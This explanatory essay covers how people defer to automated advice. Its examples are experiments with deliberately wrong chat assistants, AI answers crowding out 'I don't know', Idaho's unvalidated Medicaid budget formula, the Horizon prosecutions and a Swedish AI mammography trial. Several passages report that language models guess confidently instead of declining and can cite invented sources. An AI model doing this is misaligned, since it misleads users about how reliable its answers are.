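In the first experiment, the bad assistant lowered accuracy by 14 points, and people consulted it on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it did no harm when people didn't consult it, then it replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations. People followed it in about 80 of every 100, so in roughly 53 of those 80 they would have been wrong without it too. Some of them had surely stopped thinking, but the experiment cannot show how many.

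The calculator example raises a further difficulty. Someone who types in a long sum and copies down the total doesn't check it either, but nobody would say she had surrendered her judgement, because she has good evidence that calculators add correctly. She differs from someone who copies a chat assistant's answer mostly in how much she knows about the tool's reliability, which is Fry's distinction again. Shaw and Nave partly accept this, since they say surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

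### Whether following was the best policy

In these experiments the assistant was right about half the time, so a participant who copied it on every puzzle would have scored about 50%. The table compares this with people's scores when they worked alone and when they could choose whether to use the assistant. The second figure in the first row is the average of Shaw and Nave's results for good and bad advice.

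| Condition | Right when alone | Right with the assistant | Right if always copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 33% | 39% | 50% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% | 50% |

In four of the five conditions, people would have scored higher by always copying a rigged assistant than by working alone, though usually by only a few points. The puzzles were hard enough that even an assistant that was wrong half the time was slightly more accurate than most people were on their own. Under the time limit, people would have scored about 11 points more by always copying it than they did by choosing when to use it. Only the people who got payment and feedback did clearly better alone than they would have by copying.

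The participants did not know about the hidden prompts, so it is fairer to judge them by what they had reason to believe. Someone whose everyday assistant usually gets such things right might have expected this one to be right nine times out of ten. She would then have expected to get 90% right by copying its answers and 46% by working alone. Following the assistant would have been reasonable, as it was for the Trivago users who believed the advertisements, and it would have failed for the same reason.

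Her third option was to check the answer. These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. Once somebody has suggested 10 cents, one addition shows that the total comes to $1.20. A participant who did this for every answer could have kept the assistant's right answers and caught most of its wrong ones. Those who followed the assistant can be criticized for skipping a check that takes a few seconds. But without the payment they lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so by the checking rule they had no selfish reason to spend even those few seconds.

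Feedback gives people another reason to change their policy, because it is evidence about the assistant. Suppose a participant is 95% sure that the assistant is right 95% of the time, and allows a 5% chance that it is right only half the time. If she learns that it was wrong on two of the first three puzzles she used it for, the chance that it is right only half the time rises to about 73%. Three results are enough to make her cautious because a good assistant would rarely make errors. People without feedback got no such evidence unless they solved the puzzle themselves, so it is not strange that they continued to trust the assistant.

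### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to answer. In ordinary life, people can also decide that they don't know, which protects them from acting on a guess. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having an AI answer available affects that decision.

Researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who each answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say that they didn't know or leave the answer blank. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that people seldom write about online, so the model's answers were almost always wrong.

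In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed recorded wrong answers instead. People without the AI then declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

The last three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. All percentages in the table are shares of the questions asked.

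| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5, AI answer always shown, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5, AI answer always shown, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having money at stake helped a little. People who could lose money asked the AI less often and gave more correct answers when it was available. In the last two experiments, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having money at stake would have less effect on how often people declined when the AI was available, but the results did not support this.

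They measured confidence only in the third experiment, where it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake and from 38 to 74 when it was. They write in the abstract that confidence nearly doubled, which fits the people who could win or lose money, but among the others it was about two and a half times as high.

With these payments, answering makes sense only when one is more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, people who could win or lose money but had no AI were right on 27% of the questions and wrong on 32%, so on average they lost about 3 cents over six questions. Those with the AI were right on 16% and wrong on 76%, and lost about 36 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

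The effect was about as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when people had to request it. This is relevant to search pages, where summaries appear automatically. It also suggests that the earlier results weren't due to people feeling committed to an answer because they had chosen to ask for it.

### What the film questions cannot show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI did badly, to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly relying on a good tool. This only partly rules it out, because whether reliance is sensible depends on what the user has reason to believe about the tool, and participants did not know the questions had been chosen this way. Anyone who thought the AI's answers were right more than half the time was correct to use them, even with money at stake.

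Because of the choice of questions, the experiments also can't show how often chat assistants are wrong, or that having one makes people less accurate in general. Accuracy would presumably have gone up on questions the AI could answer. The researchers tried the same six questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were frequently right on all but the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants with one of those models might well have been more accurate than the people who had no AI.

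The experiments also can't show that people say "I don't know" too rarely when they use an assistant. If the assistant gives good answers, people know more and should say it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would drop as much with an AI that is usually right.

Even so, the AI's wrong answers replaced right answers as well as "I don't know." Among people with no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from about 28% to 9%, so on nearly one question in five the AI's answer replaced a right one they would otherwise have given. If they had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer, that share would not have fallen. On Zagzebski's account, deference should replace people's own answers in this way. Lange's worry about that account also applies, because a viewer who remembers the film has a reason that plausibly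 played no part in the model's answer.

### Checking as a routine

Both sets of experiments suggest that people check assistants' answers too little, but neither observed people using a familiar assistant for their own work. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them daily users of chatbots, what they normally do. Two-thirds agreed that "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", and about one in ten disagreed. When asked which outputs they always verified, 68% named facts and 52% named numbers.

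Pyae found almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them, although researchers on automation have usually assumed that people check less as they trust more. One respondent wrote that they usually trust the answers but always check them. Pyae concludes that frequent users check out of routine, not because they suspect a particular answer.

This idea is attractive because a routine doesn't depend on the user feeling doubt at the right moment. Someone who always looks up a dosage will catch a wrong one however convincing it sounds. As under the checking rule, she has chosen what to check by the kind of question and how serious an error would be. She can keep most of the benefits of the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes by leaving everything else unchecked.

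But the survey is weak evidence that many people do this. Pyae recruited volunteers from online technology communities, and 70% of them were students. They reported their own behaviour, and may have overstated how often they check because most people know they are supposed to. The zero correlation is also uncertain. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. Those figures are consistent with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less.

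It is also unclear what the respondents meant by double-checking. Some may have looked in a textbook. Others may have asked the chatbot whether it was sure, or had it answer again, which is not a check in the sense used here because the second answer isn't independent of the first. Pew recorded what Google users did, and they opened the cited sources on 1% of visits. Both findings can be true, because most searches are not about anything people will act on and Pew's panel was much more like the general public than the survey respondents were. But records of what people did are better evidence of how often they check than what they say they do.

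### Why a confident answer is weak evidence

People judge one another's reliability partly by manner. When a colleague pauses, qualifies a claim or offers to look something up, it helps others judge how much she knows. A chat assistant can show all these signs of care and still give a wrong answer.

A language model produces an answer by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, whether or not its training included the fact in question. Its fluency comes from what it has learned about language in general, so an invented date reads as fluently as a real one. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, both right and wrong answers came with explanations. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the assistant had been set to be right or wrong.

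A model could give users a much better signal by declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge to do so. But Marcoccia and colleagues describe language models as notorious for rarely expressing uncertainty, even then.

To see how this reluctance can harm a user, suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 30, the first model answers 18 incorrectly and the second answers 3 incorrectly, and they decline to answer the rest.

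| | Guesses on 60% | Guesses on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 12 | 27 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 20% | 4% |

The two models can answer the same number of questions correctly, but an answer from the first is about five times as likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where a check cost £5 and an error £100, checking was worthwhile when the error rate was above 5.6%. A user with those costs would do best to check every answer from the first model and none from the second.

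She can't easily tell from her own conversations which kind she has. The first model declines less often, which could mean that it knows more or that it guesses when it doesn't know. To find out, she would have to check its answers against other sources, which is the work she hoped to avoid. She may prefer the model that guesses more, because it seems more helpful.

An AI Overview raises a similar problem, because its absence might also be a signal. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Google's statement that its systems show summaries where they have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If that worked well, the appearance of a summary would be evidence that it was right. But Google doesn't publish the criteria or thresholds, so users can't judge how strong that evidence is.

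### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to have the assistant say how sure it is. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers when a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." came before them. The benefit depends on where the phrase appears.

Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and it hedges on 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. The hedged answers are wrong 40% of the time and the others less than 5%. With the same costs as before, and a check that catches 90% of errors, a user who checks only the 15 hedged answers gains £465 on balance, compared with £400 if she checks all 100. But if the assistant hedges at random, about 10% of the hedged answers will be wrong, just like the rest, so the hedges won't help her choose which answers to check. A standard warning under every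 answer won't help her choose either.

Another approach is to show the evidence. When Pyae asked people what would make them confident enough not to double-check, they most often asked for sources. Warren and colleagues report that in one earlier experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the assistant listed its sources, although they clicked on the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had vetted those sources and they were good. If the mere presence of links reassures people, bad or invented links may reassure them too, as has happened with some lawyers.

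Warren and colleagues tested what happens when reading the evidence takes almost no effort. They had 208 online workers judge claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, which gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Depending on the group, it explained its verdict, its uncertainty, or neither. Two documents the AI had used were a click away in the same window. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

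Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful thing on the screen, whether or not the AI was right and however certain it was. They used the documents less when they got an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed poor. People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This is closer to the traditional view of trust and checking than to Pyae's.

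The result is encouraging about evidence, but the setting gave participants unusually good reason to read it. Their only task was to evaluate the AI's verdict, and the researchers had picked out the relevant documents for them. In a pilot, some people concentrated on the documents so much that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit. Outside the study, a link to a forty-page leaflet won't much help somebody searching on her phone for a child's dose of paracetamol, but a quotation of the relevant line might. People may also call evidence useful without making better decisions with it.

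A third approach, known as cognitive forcing, is to make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Its main advantage is making disagreements visible. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nearly half of the answers people gave on their own were right. If people with the right answer had written it down first, they would have noticed when the assistant's answer was different and had a reason to do the addition. The rest would often have seen the assistant give the same wrong answer they had. On the film questions, people who first wrote "I don't know" would at least have had a record of it when they rated their confidence.

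But writing an answer first takes the effort that the assistant was supposed to save. It also doesn't help someone who knows nothing about the subject, and it may encourage people to stick to a worse answer than the AI's, as the recruiters did when they overruled good advice. It is therefore better suited to work such as medical diagnosis, where the user is competent and can settle a disagreement by checking, than to ordinary searches.

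Payment with feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory, because people ask the assistant when they don't already have the right answer. An employer could occasionally mix in questions with known answers and tell staff afterwards how they and the assistant did. Staff would learn how reliable the assistant is on their own kind of work, and the employer would learn whether anyone was still checking its answers.

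Individual users have no employer to do this for them, and the company that provides the assistant can measure how often the assistant guesses much more easily than they can. The company could show that rate for each kind of question next to the answer box, or have the model decline to answer more often and accept that some customers will find it less impressive. If it does neither, users have to check the answers themselves without knowing which ones need checking.

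## A benefits formula nobody had validated: Idaho's budget tool

Each year, an Idaho state formula set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The budgets limited what Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, would spend on the care that let these adults live at home instead of in an institution. Recipients could not ignore the result as people can ignore a chat assistant's answer. Around 2011 many of their budgets suddenly fell. In an interview for Stanley's *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), the recipients' lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, recalled cuts of 20% or 30%. In January 2012 the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took up their case, K.W. v. Armstrong, against the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare. This case is the basis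 for Fry's main example of an algorithm whose quality nobody had established.

### From answers to dollars

Judge B. Lynn Winmill described how the tool worked in *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2012). Once a year, an assessor working for a contractor visited each participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and filled in a six-page Inventory of Individual Needs. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a spreadsheet, which converted each one into a dollar amount.

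The spreadsheet started from a sum called the constant and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For a participant known as K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 included these steps:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

Her other answers then moved the total up or down until the spreadsheet reached her final budget.

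A formula of this kind is usually a linear regression, a statistical method that sets the amounts so that the totals fit past records as closely as possible. The Department had derived its amounts from records of participants' needs and of the claims Medicaid had paid for them. If Idaho's formula was a regression, the $3,190.68 subtracted for K.C.'s age meant that people her age had cost about that much less than others with similar answers, not that anyone had judged they needed less care.

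A prediction of average cost makes a poor spending limit. Suppose two people give identical answers, but one needs $30,000 of care and the other $50,000. The formula allows each of them $40,000, which is exactly right on average but gives one $10,000 more than she needs and leaves the other $10,000 short.

The Department also had a rule for large changes. If the formula's result differed from last year's budget by more than 25%, the Department used a higher or lower figure from the spreadsheet instead. It gave participants an example in which the formula's result is $40,800, the lower figure $24,000 and the upper figure $57,600:

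| Last year's budget | Change under the formula | This year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

The rule protects the person in the top row from a large cut. But the formula gives the person in the bottom row a 28% increase, and the rule turns it into a 25% cut. Small differences in last year's budget can also have large effects. Someone whose budget last year was $54,300 would get $40,800, while someone with the same needs and a budget of $54,500 would get $57,600. The Department wrote this example to help participants understand their budgets, and Judge Winmill quoted it without remarking on the result. Anyone could have spotted the problem by hand, but only by asking whether the amounts made sense, not just how the spreadsheet produced them.

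### The records behind the formula

Four years later, in his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho traced what had happened to the data.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly wrong records | about 2,200 |
| After removing Medicaid numbers that matched nothing | about 1,570 |
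| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Used by the software | 733 |

One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software rejected the last 265 records because they lacked assessment data, but the Department did not find out why at the time.

The decision puts the loss at 66% of the original sample, and Eppink puts it at two-thirds. But the Department built the tool with only 733 of its 3,512 records, a loss of 79%. Both figures seem to leave out the 1,300 or so records that the Department discarded at the start.

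The Department argued that 733 records were still enough. A random sample of that size from the programme's roughly 3,600 participants would have given a good estimate of their average cost, usually within about $1,500 if individual costs had a standard deviation of $20,000. But these were the records left after a series of errors had eliminated the others. Suppose a fifth of participants need $80,000 of care and the rest need $40,000, so the true average is $48,000. If the costlier group's records had more errors and make up only a tenth of those left, the average comes out at $44,000. Collecting more records in the same way would not correct this. A formula that takes needs into account avoids some of this bias, but only if the form captures what makes a person's care expensive.

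There was evidence that the surviving records were unrepresentative. Derrick Snow, the Department's analyst, found that the region around Caldwell had substantially fewer records than its size warranted, and thought a change in its record-keeping was the cause. Eppink describes a more serious problem, saying that the state's own testing had found disproportionate results in different parts of Idaho that nobody could explain. The missing records could have produced such results, but the 2016 decision mentions only the gap in the data. Eppink also says that the plaintiffs' experts found fundamental statistical flaws in the formula's structure. Judge Winmill noted that the two sides' experts disagreed vigorously about how to correct the tool, but he did not rule on that dispute or on those flaws.

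### How often the tool was wrong

Jean Christensen, a programme manager, estimated that about 15% of the 3,600 participants (540 people) might need more than the tool gave them, and Snow estimated up to 10% (360 people). Neither estimate came from a proper test, because the Department had never checked how many people received too little. It also knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. Christensen testified that the Department had intended to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the lawsuit, in which the tool's reliability was in dispute.

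The Department argued in its defence that participants spent less than their budgets on average. Judge Winmill replied that an average can hide hundreds of people whose budgets are too small. The statistic is even weaker evidence than that, because participants had to keep their care plans within their budgets. Average spending could therefore hardly have exceeded the average budget, however inadequate the budgets were. In the example of the two people allowed $40,000 each, one spends $30,000 and the other spends all $40,000. Their average spending is $5,000 below the limit, although the second person needs $10,000 more.

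According to the decision, officials had raised an alarming 62% of the tool's budgets that they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for reconsideration, so that rate can't be applied to all budgets. If about a quarter of participants had asked and 62% of those had succeeded, about 15% of all participants would have received an increase, which matches Christensen's estimate. Still, so high a success rate should have prompted the Department to investigate the tool, but it abolished the reconsideration process instead.

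Fry goes further than the court did in saying that the tool awarded benefits "at random". The spreadsheet gave the same result whenever an assessor entered the same answers and the same previous budget, and people with greater needs generally got more money. The Department estimated that most participants received enough. Judge Winmill did find that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", but in law a decision without an adequate basis can be arbitrary even if it isn't random. The difference matters because the state could only scrap a tool that set budgets at random. If the tool instead underestimates the needs of one person in eight, testing might show who those people are, and the state could correct their budgets.

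### Secrecy, and what came after it

When participants asked how the Department had calculated the cuts, it refused to tell them, calling the reasons "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. This was a strange claim, because trade secrets normally protect a business from its competitors, and the state had built the tool itself, as the University of Michigan's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* points out. Eppink (2023), in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, told the US Senate that families got access to the formulas only by suing. Eppink also says that the court ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks of the suit.

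The formula was secret for only a small part of the dispute, yet participants still could not effectively contest their budgets. One reason was the notice that told them the new amount. When the budget of K.S., another plaintiff, fell from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66, the notice did not explain why. The Department said she could work it out by comparing the new spreadsheet with the previous year's. Judge Winmill tried this and could not find the reason. K.S.'s needs did not appear to have changed, but the form had, and the state might have altered the constant or several of the amounts.

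Judge Winmill ruled in 2012 that each notice must briefly explain any change in the person's circumstances or in the system that had affected the budget. The Department objected that this would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor estimated that explaining the changes in a person's answers would take half an hour or less. The two analysts would have cost about $37 per participant a year, far less than K.S. lost. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015, and in 2016 Judge Winmill rejected the Department's third attempt at a notice.

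Participants also had trouble checking the answers that went into the formula. Some came from a copyrighted test booklet in which the assessor rated tasks such as copying a circle. The assessor then transferred the scores by hand to separate worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The Department let participants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, so they had no way to prove a scoring mistake if they suspected one.

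An appeal went first to one of two programme managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The Department had no written definition of that phrase and did not explain its refusals. Christensen expected documents such as a psychological evaluation or a doctor's report. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, said that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone and that most could not read the notice. 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help them appeal. When asked how the Department made sure that people without such help could appeal, Christensen answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

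An appeal also does little good if the person hearing it defers to the same computer program. A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes a West Virginia case in which a Medicaid computer program cut the benefits of a woman with cerebral palsy from $130,000 to $72,000. The administrative judge deferred to the program without investigating how it had produced that result, and a federal court later reversed the decision.

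### The ruling of March 2016

Judge Winmill ruled that the Idaho tool violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take people's property without fair procedures. Participants had a property interest in their benefits, so the state could not use an unreliable method to cut those benefits and leave people without a workable way to object.

He decided what procedures were fair by using a test that the US Supreme Court set out in Mathews v. Eldridge in 1976. A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much a further safeguard would help, and weighs these against the cost to the government. The test is very close to the checking rule, but it also requires the government to count the recipient's loss, which the government does not bear.

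The court gave the Department 90 days to produce plans for four things:

- letting participants see the test booklet and use it in appeals;
- finding each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut;
- defining "health and safety" and the evidence needed to show it;
- improving the tool and testing it regularly.

The judge did not forbid the state to use a formula, and wrote that he was not requiring perfection. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that budget limits were discriminatory on their face, since every state benefit has some limit. But he postponed deciding whether the cuts put particular plaintiffs at serious risk of ending up in an institution.

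The two sides settled that autumn. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the state agreed to develop a new model with participants and an outside expert and, in the meantime, to explain budgets and help people appeal. By then, the court's order blocking the cuts had restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

### The old tool is still there

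The state aimed to have a new system by 2019 but had not finished it by early 2026. The history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) shows how hard it is to replace a tool even when everyone agrees it is inadequate.

The Department chose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three candidates. In 2021 those lawyers asked for participants to have access to the scale's user's manual. The Department was willing, but the association that publishes the scale refused. Candy Dale, a federal magistrate judge, ruled that the Department must either disclose the manual to participants who asked for it in budget appeals or find another supplier (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment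 tool* (2025) quotes the ruling as saying that hiding the manual "defies logic". The court noted in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* that the publisher was selling the manual on its public website at the time. The publisher stopped working with Idaho after the ruling, and the Department had to start again.

Judge Winmill did not blame the Department for this, since nobody in the working group had foreseen the problem. But the Department had put off the new system on its own initiative, because federal pandemic funding would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It missed a June 2022 court deadline without asking for more time. In March 2025 Winmill held the Department in contempt, though he called the decision close, and ordered it to pay a year of the plaintiffs' legal costs for monitoring the settlement. A special master, an outside expert the court appointed in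 2024, is helping to choose a replacement system.

By September 2025 the state had shortlisted three assessments and expected to choose one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. But the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the Department as still looking for a model and "back to square one". The council's *Draft 2027-2031 Plan* still lists work on the settlement among its goals.

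In the meantime, the old tool remains in use. In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises participants the highest budget they have received since 1 July 2011. The tool can still raise a participant's budget but can no longer cut it, which removes most of the harm but doesn't make the tool more accurate.

The delay has also affected the companies that provide care at home. In 2022 the legislature raised payments to them, partly to fund services under the new system. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that lawmakers have now cut those payments by $21.8 million for the coming year because the new system never arrived. The bill's supporters say rates will still be 33% higher than four years ago, while the owner of one company told lawmakers that the cuts would force some providers to close.

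### Why officials believed the number

Idaho had sensible reasons to want a formula. Its money was limited, and the Department argued in the contempt dispute that calculating budgets only for participants who chose to have one could raise costs and lead to waiting lists. Automation also kept administrative costs down. A formula can also be fairer than an official's discretion, because an articulate family cannot argue its way to a larger budget. In practice, this tool was less consistent than it looked. The amounts were the same for everyone, but assessors could score the same person differently, and the 25% rule could give people with identical answers very different budgets. Idaho's reasons supported having some formula, but they were not evidence that this one was accurate.

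Officials had a figure for each participant that was exact to the cent, which made it look like a measurement. The spreadsheet also gave lower and upper figures, which in the Department's example were 41% below and above the main result. If those margins reflected statistical uncertainty, as their name suggests, the formula could be far off for any one person. The Department used the lower and upper figures as alternative budgets rather than as a warning.

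Eppink asked each official he questioned under oath how the assessment became a dollar amount. Each said that somebody else knew, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle." He is the opposing lawyer, so his account is not neutral, but it fits the Department's failure to test the tool. Each official could believe they were relying on a colleague's expertise, though nobody had taken on the job of checking that the amounts were right.

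The participants were most likely to notice an error, because they would run short of care. But each saw only her own case and could not tell whether the assessor had misjudged her, someone had miscopied a score, or the formula did not suit people like her. The Department had everyone's records and could have looked for a pattern, but it had no financial reason to, since a budget that was too low saved the state money. Under its procedures, the calculated budget stood unless the participant proved that she needed more, and the Department never had to show that the tool was accurate.

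Testing the tool would have cost little compared with the money at stake. Eppink estimates that the plaintiffs spent about $50,000 examining it, less than 0.2% of the $30 million a year that the court's order restored. He doubts that state agencies will pay for such testing unless lawsuits make them bear the cost of errors. The problem extends beyond Idaho, since many states use algorithms from private contractors to decide who gets care at home, according to WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025).

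### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which puts the burden on the person who disputes its output. Before 2000, prosecutors had to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament dropped that requirement after the Law Commission criticised it as impractical. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, were charged with offences such as theft and false accounting because of shortfalls recorded by Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases. To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court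 of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the system's problems, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The presumption remained in force after those convictions were quashed. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on how to reform it from January to April 2025. Restoring the old rule could require prosecutors to prove that a phone worked every time they relied on a text message. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had suggested a narrower rule to the ministry, under which anyone relying on a computer system in court would first have to disclose its known errors and how its operators manage them. That would have helped the sub-postmasters, because such records existed, but it would have helped less in Idaho, where the Department had hardly tested its tool and had few records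 to disclose.

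## AI reading of mammograms: trust backed by a trial

Researchers in Sweden tested an AI system for breast screening in a trial of about 106,000 women before concluding that radiologists could safely do less checking, whereas Idaho used its budget formula for years without validating it.

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. In the region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, so the check is not fully independent. Double reading also takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000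 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings.

### How a risk score decided who got a second reader

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women at four Swedish screening sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the image without them. It also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

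In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, the highest score. If 10,000 women have 60 detectable cancers, and 53 of these are among the 1,000 women with the highest scores, about 1 in 19 of those women has a cancer, compared with about 1 in 1,300 of the other 9,000. A mammogram given a second reading is then nearly 70 times as likely to show a cancer if it scored 10 than if it scored lower. This applies the checking rule with a different chance of error for each image, and it requires that somebody has already compared the scores with known outcomes.

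At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the radiologists gave up less checking than this might suggest. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, which got standard double reading instead.

The researchers also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had joined, which required the AI group's detection rate to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women. That threshold was low enough that the AI group could have found 40% fewer cancers than standard reading, which found 5.1 per 1,000, and still passed. The AI group found 6.1 per 1,000, and the trial continued.

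### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the results on cancers that appeared between screenings. The table combines the two, and some of its counts are calculated from the published totals and rates.

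| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

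Interval cancers, those found between screenings, are the main test of what a screening system misses. They also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. A false alarm is discovered within weeks, when further tests find nothing, but a woman whose cancer is missed is told that her mammogram is clear, and usually nobody looks again until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening. The trial therefore followed the women for at least two years.

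Only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, according to Lång and colleagues. Others may have grown quickly or been invisible on the X-ray, so not every interval cancer is a reading error. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of these other cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers between the groups would suggest a difference in how radiologists read the images.

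The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, though it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

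The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, in which case treating them did no good. Hernström and colleagues have some evidence that few were harmless. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and the increase was mainly in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Among non-invasive cancers, AI support did not increase detection of the lowest grade, which is the least likely to be dangerous. Earlier treatment probably helped many of these women, but the trial did not measure how many lives it saved.

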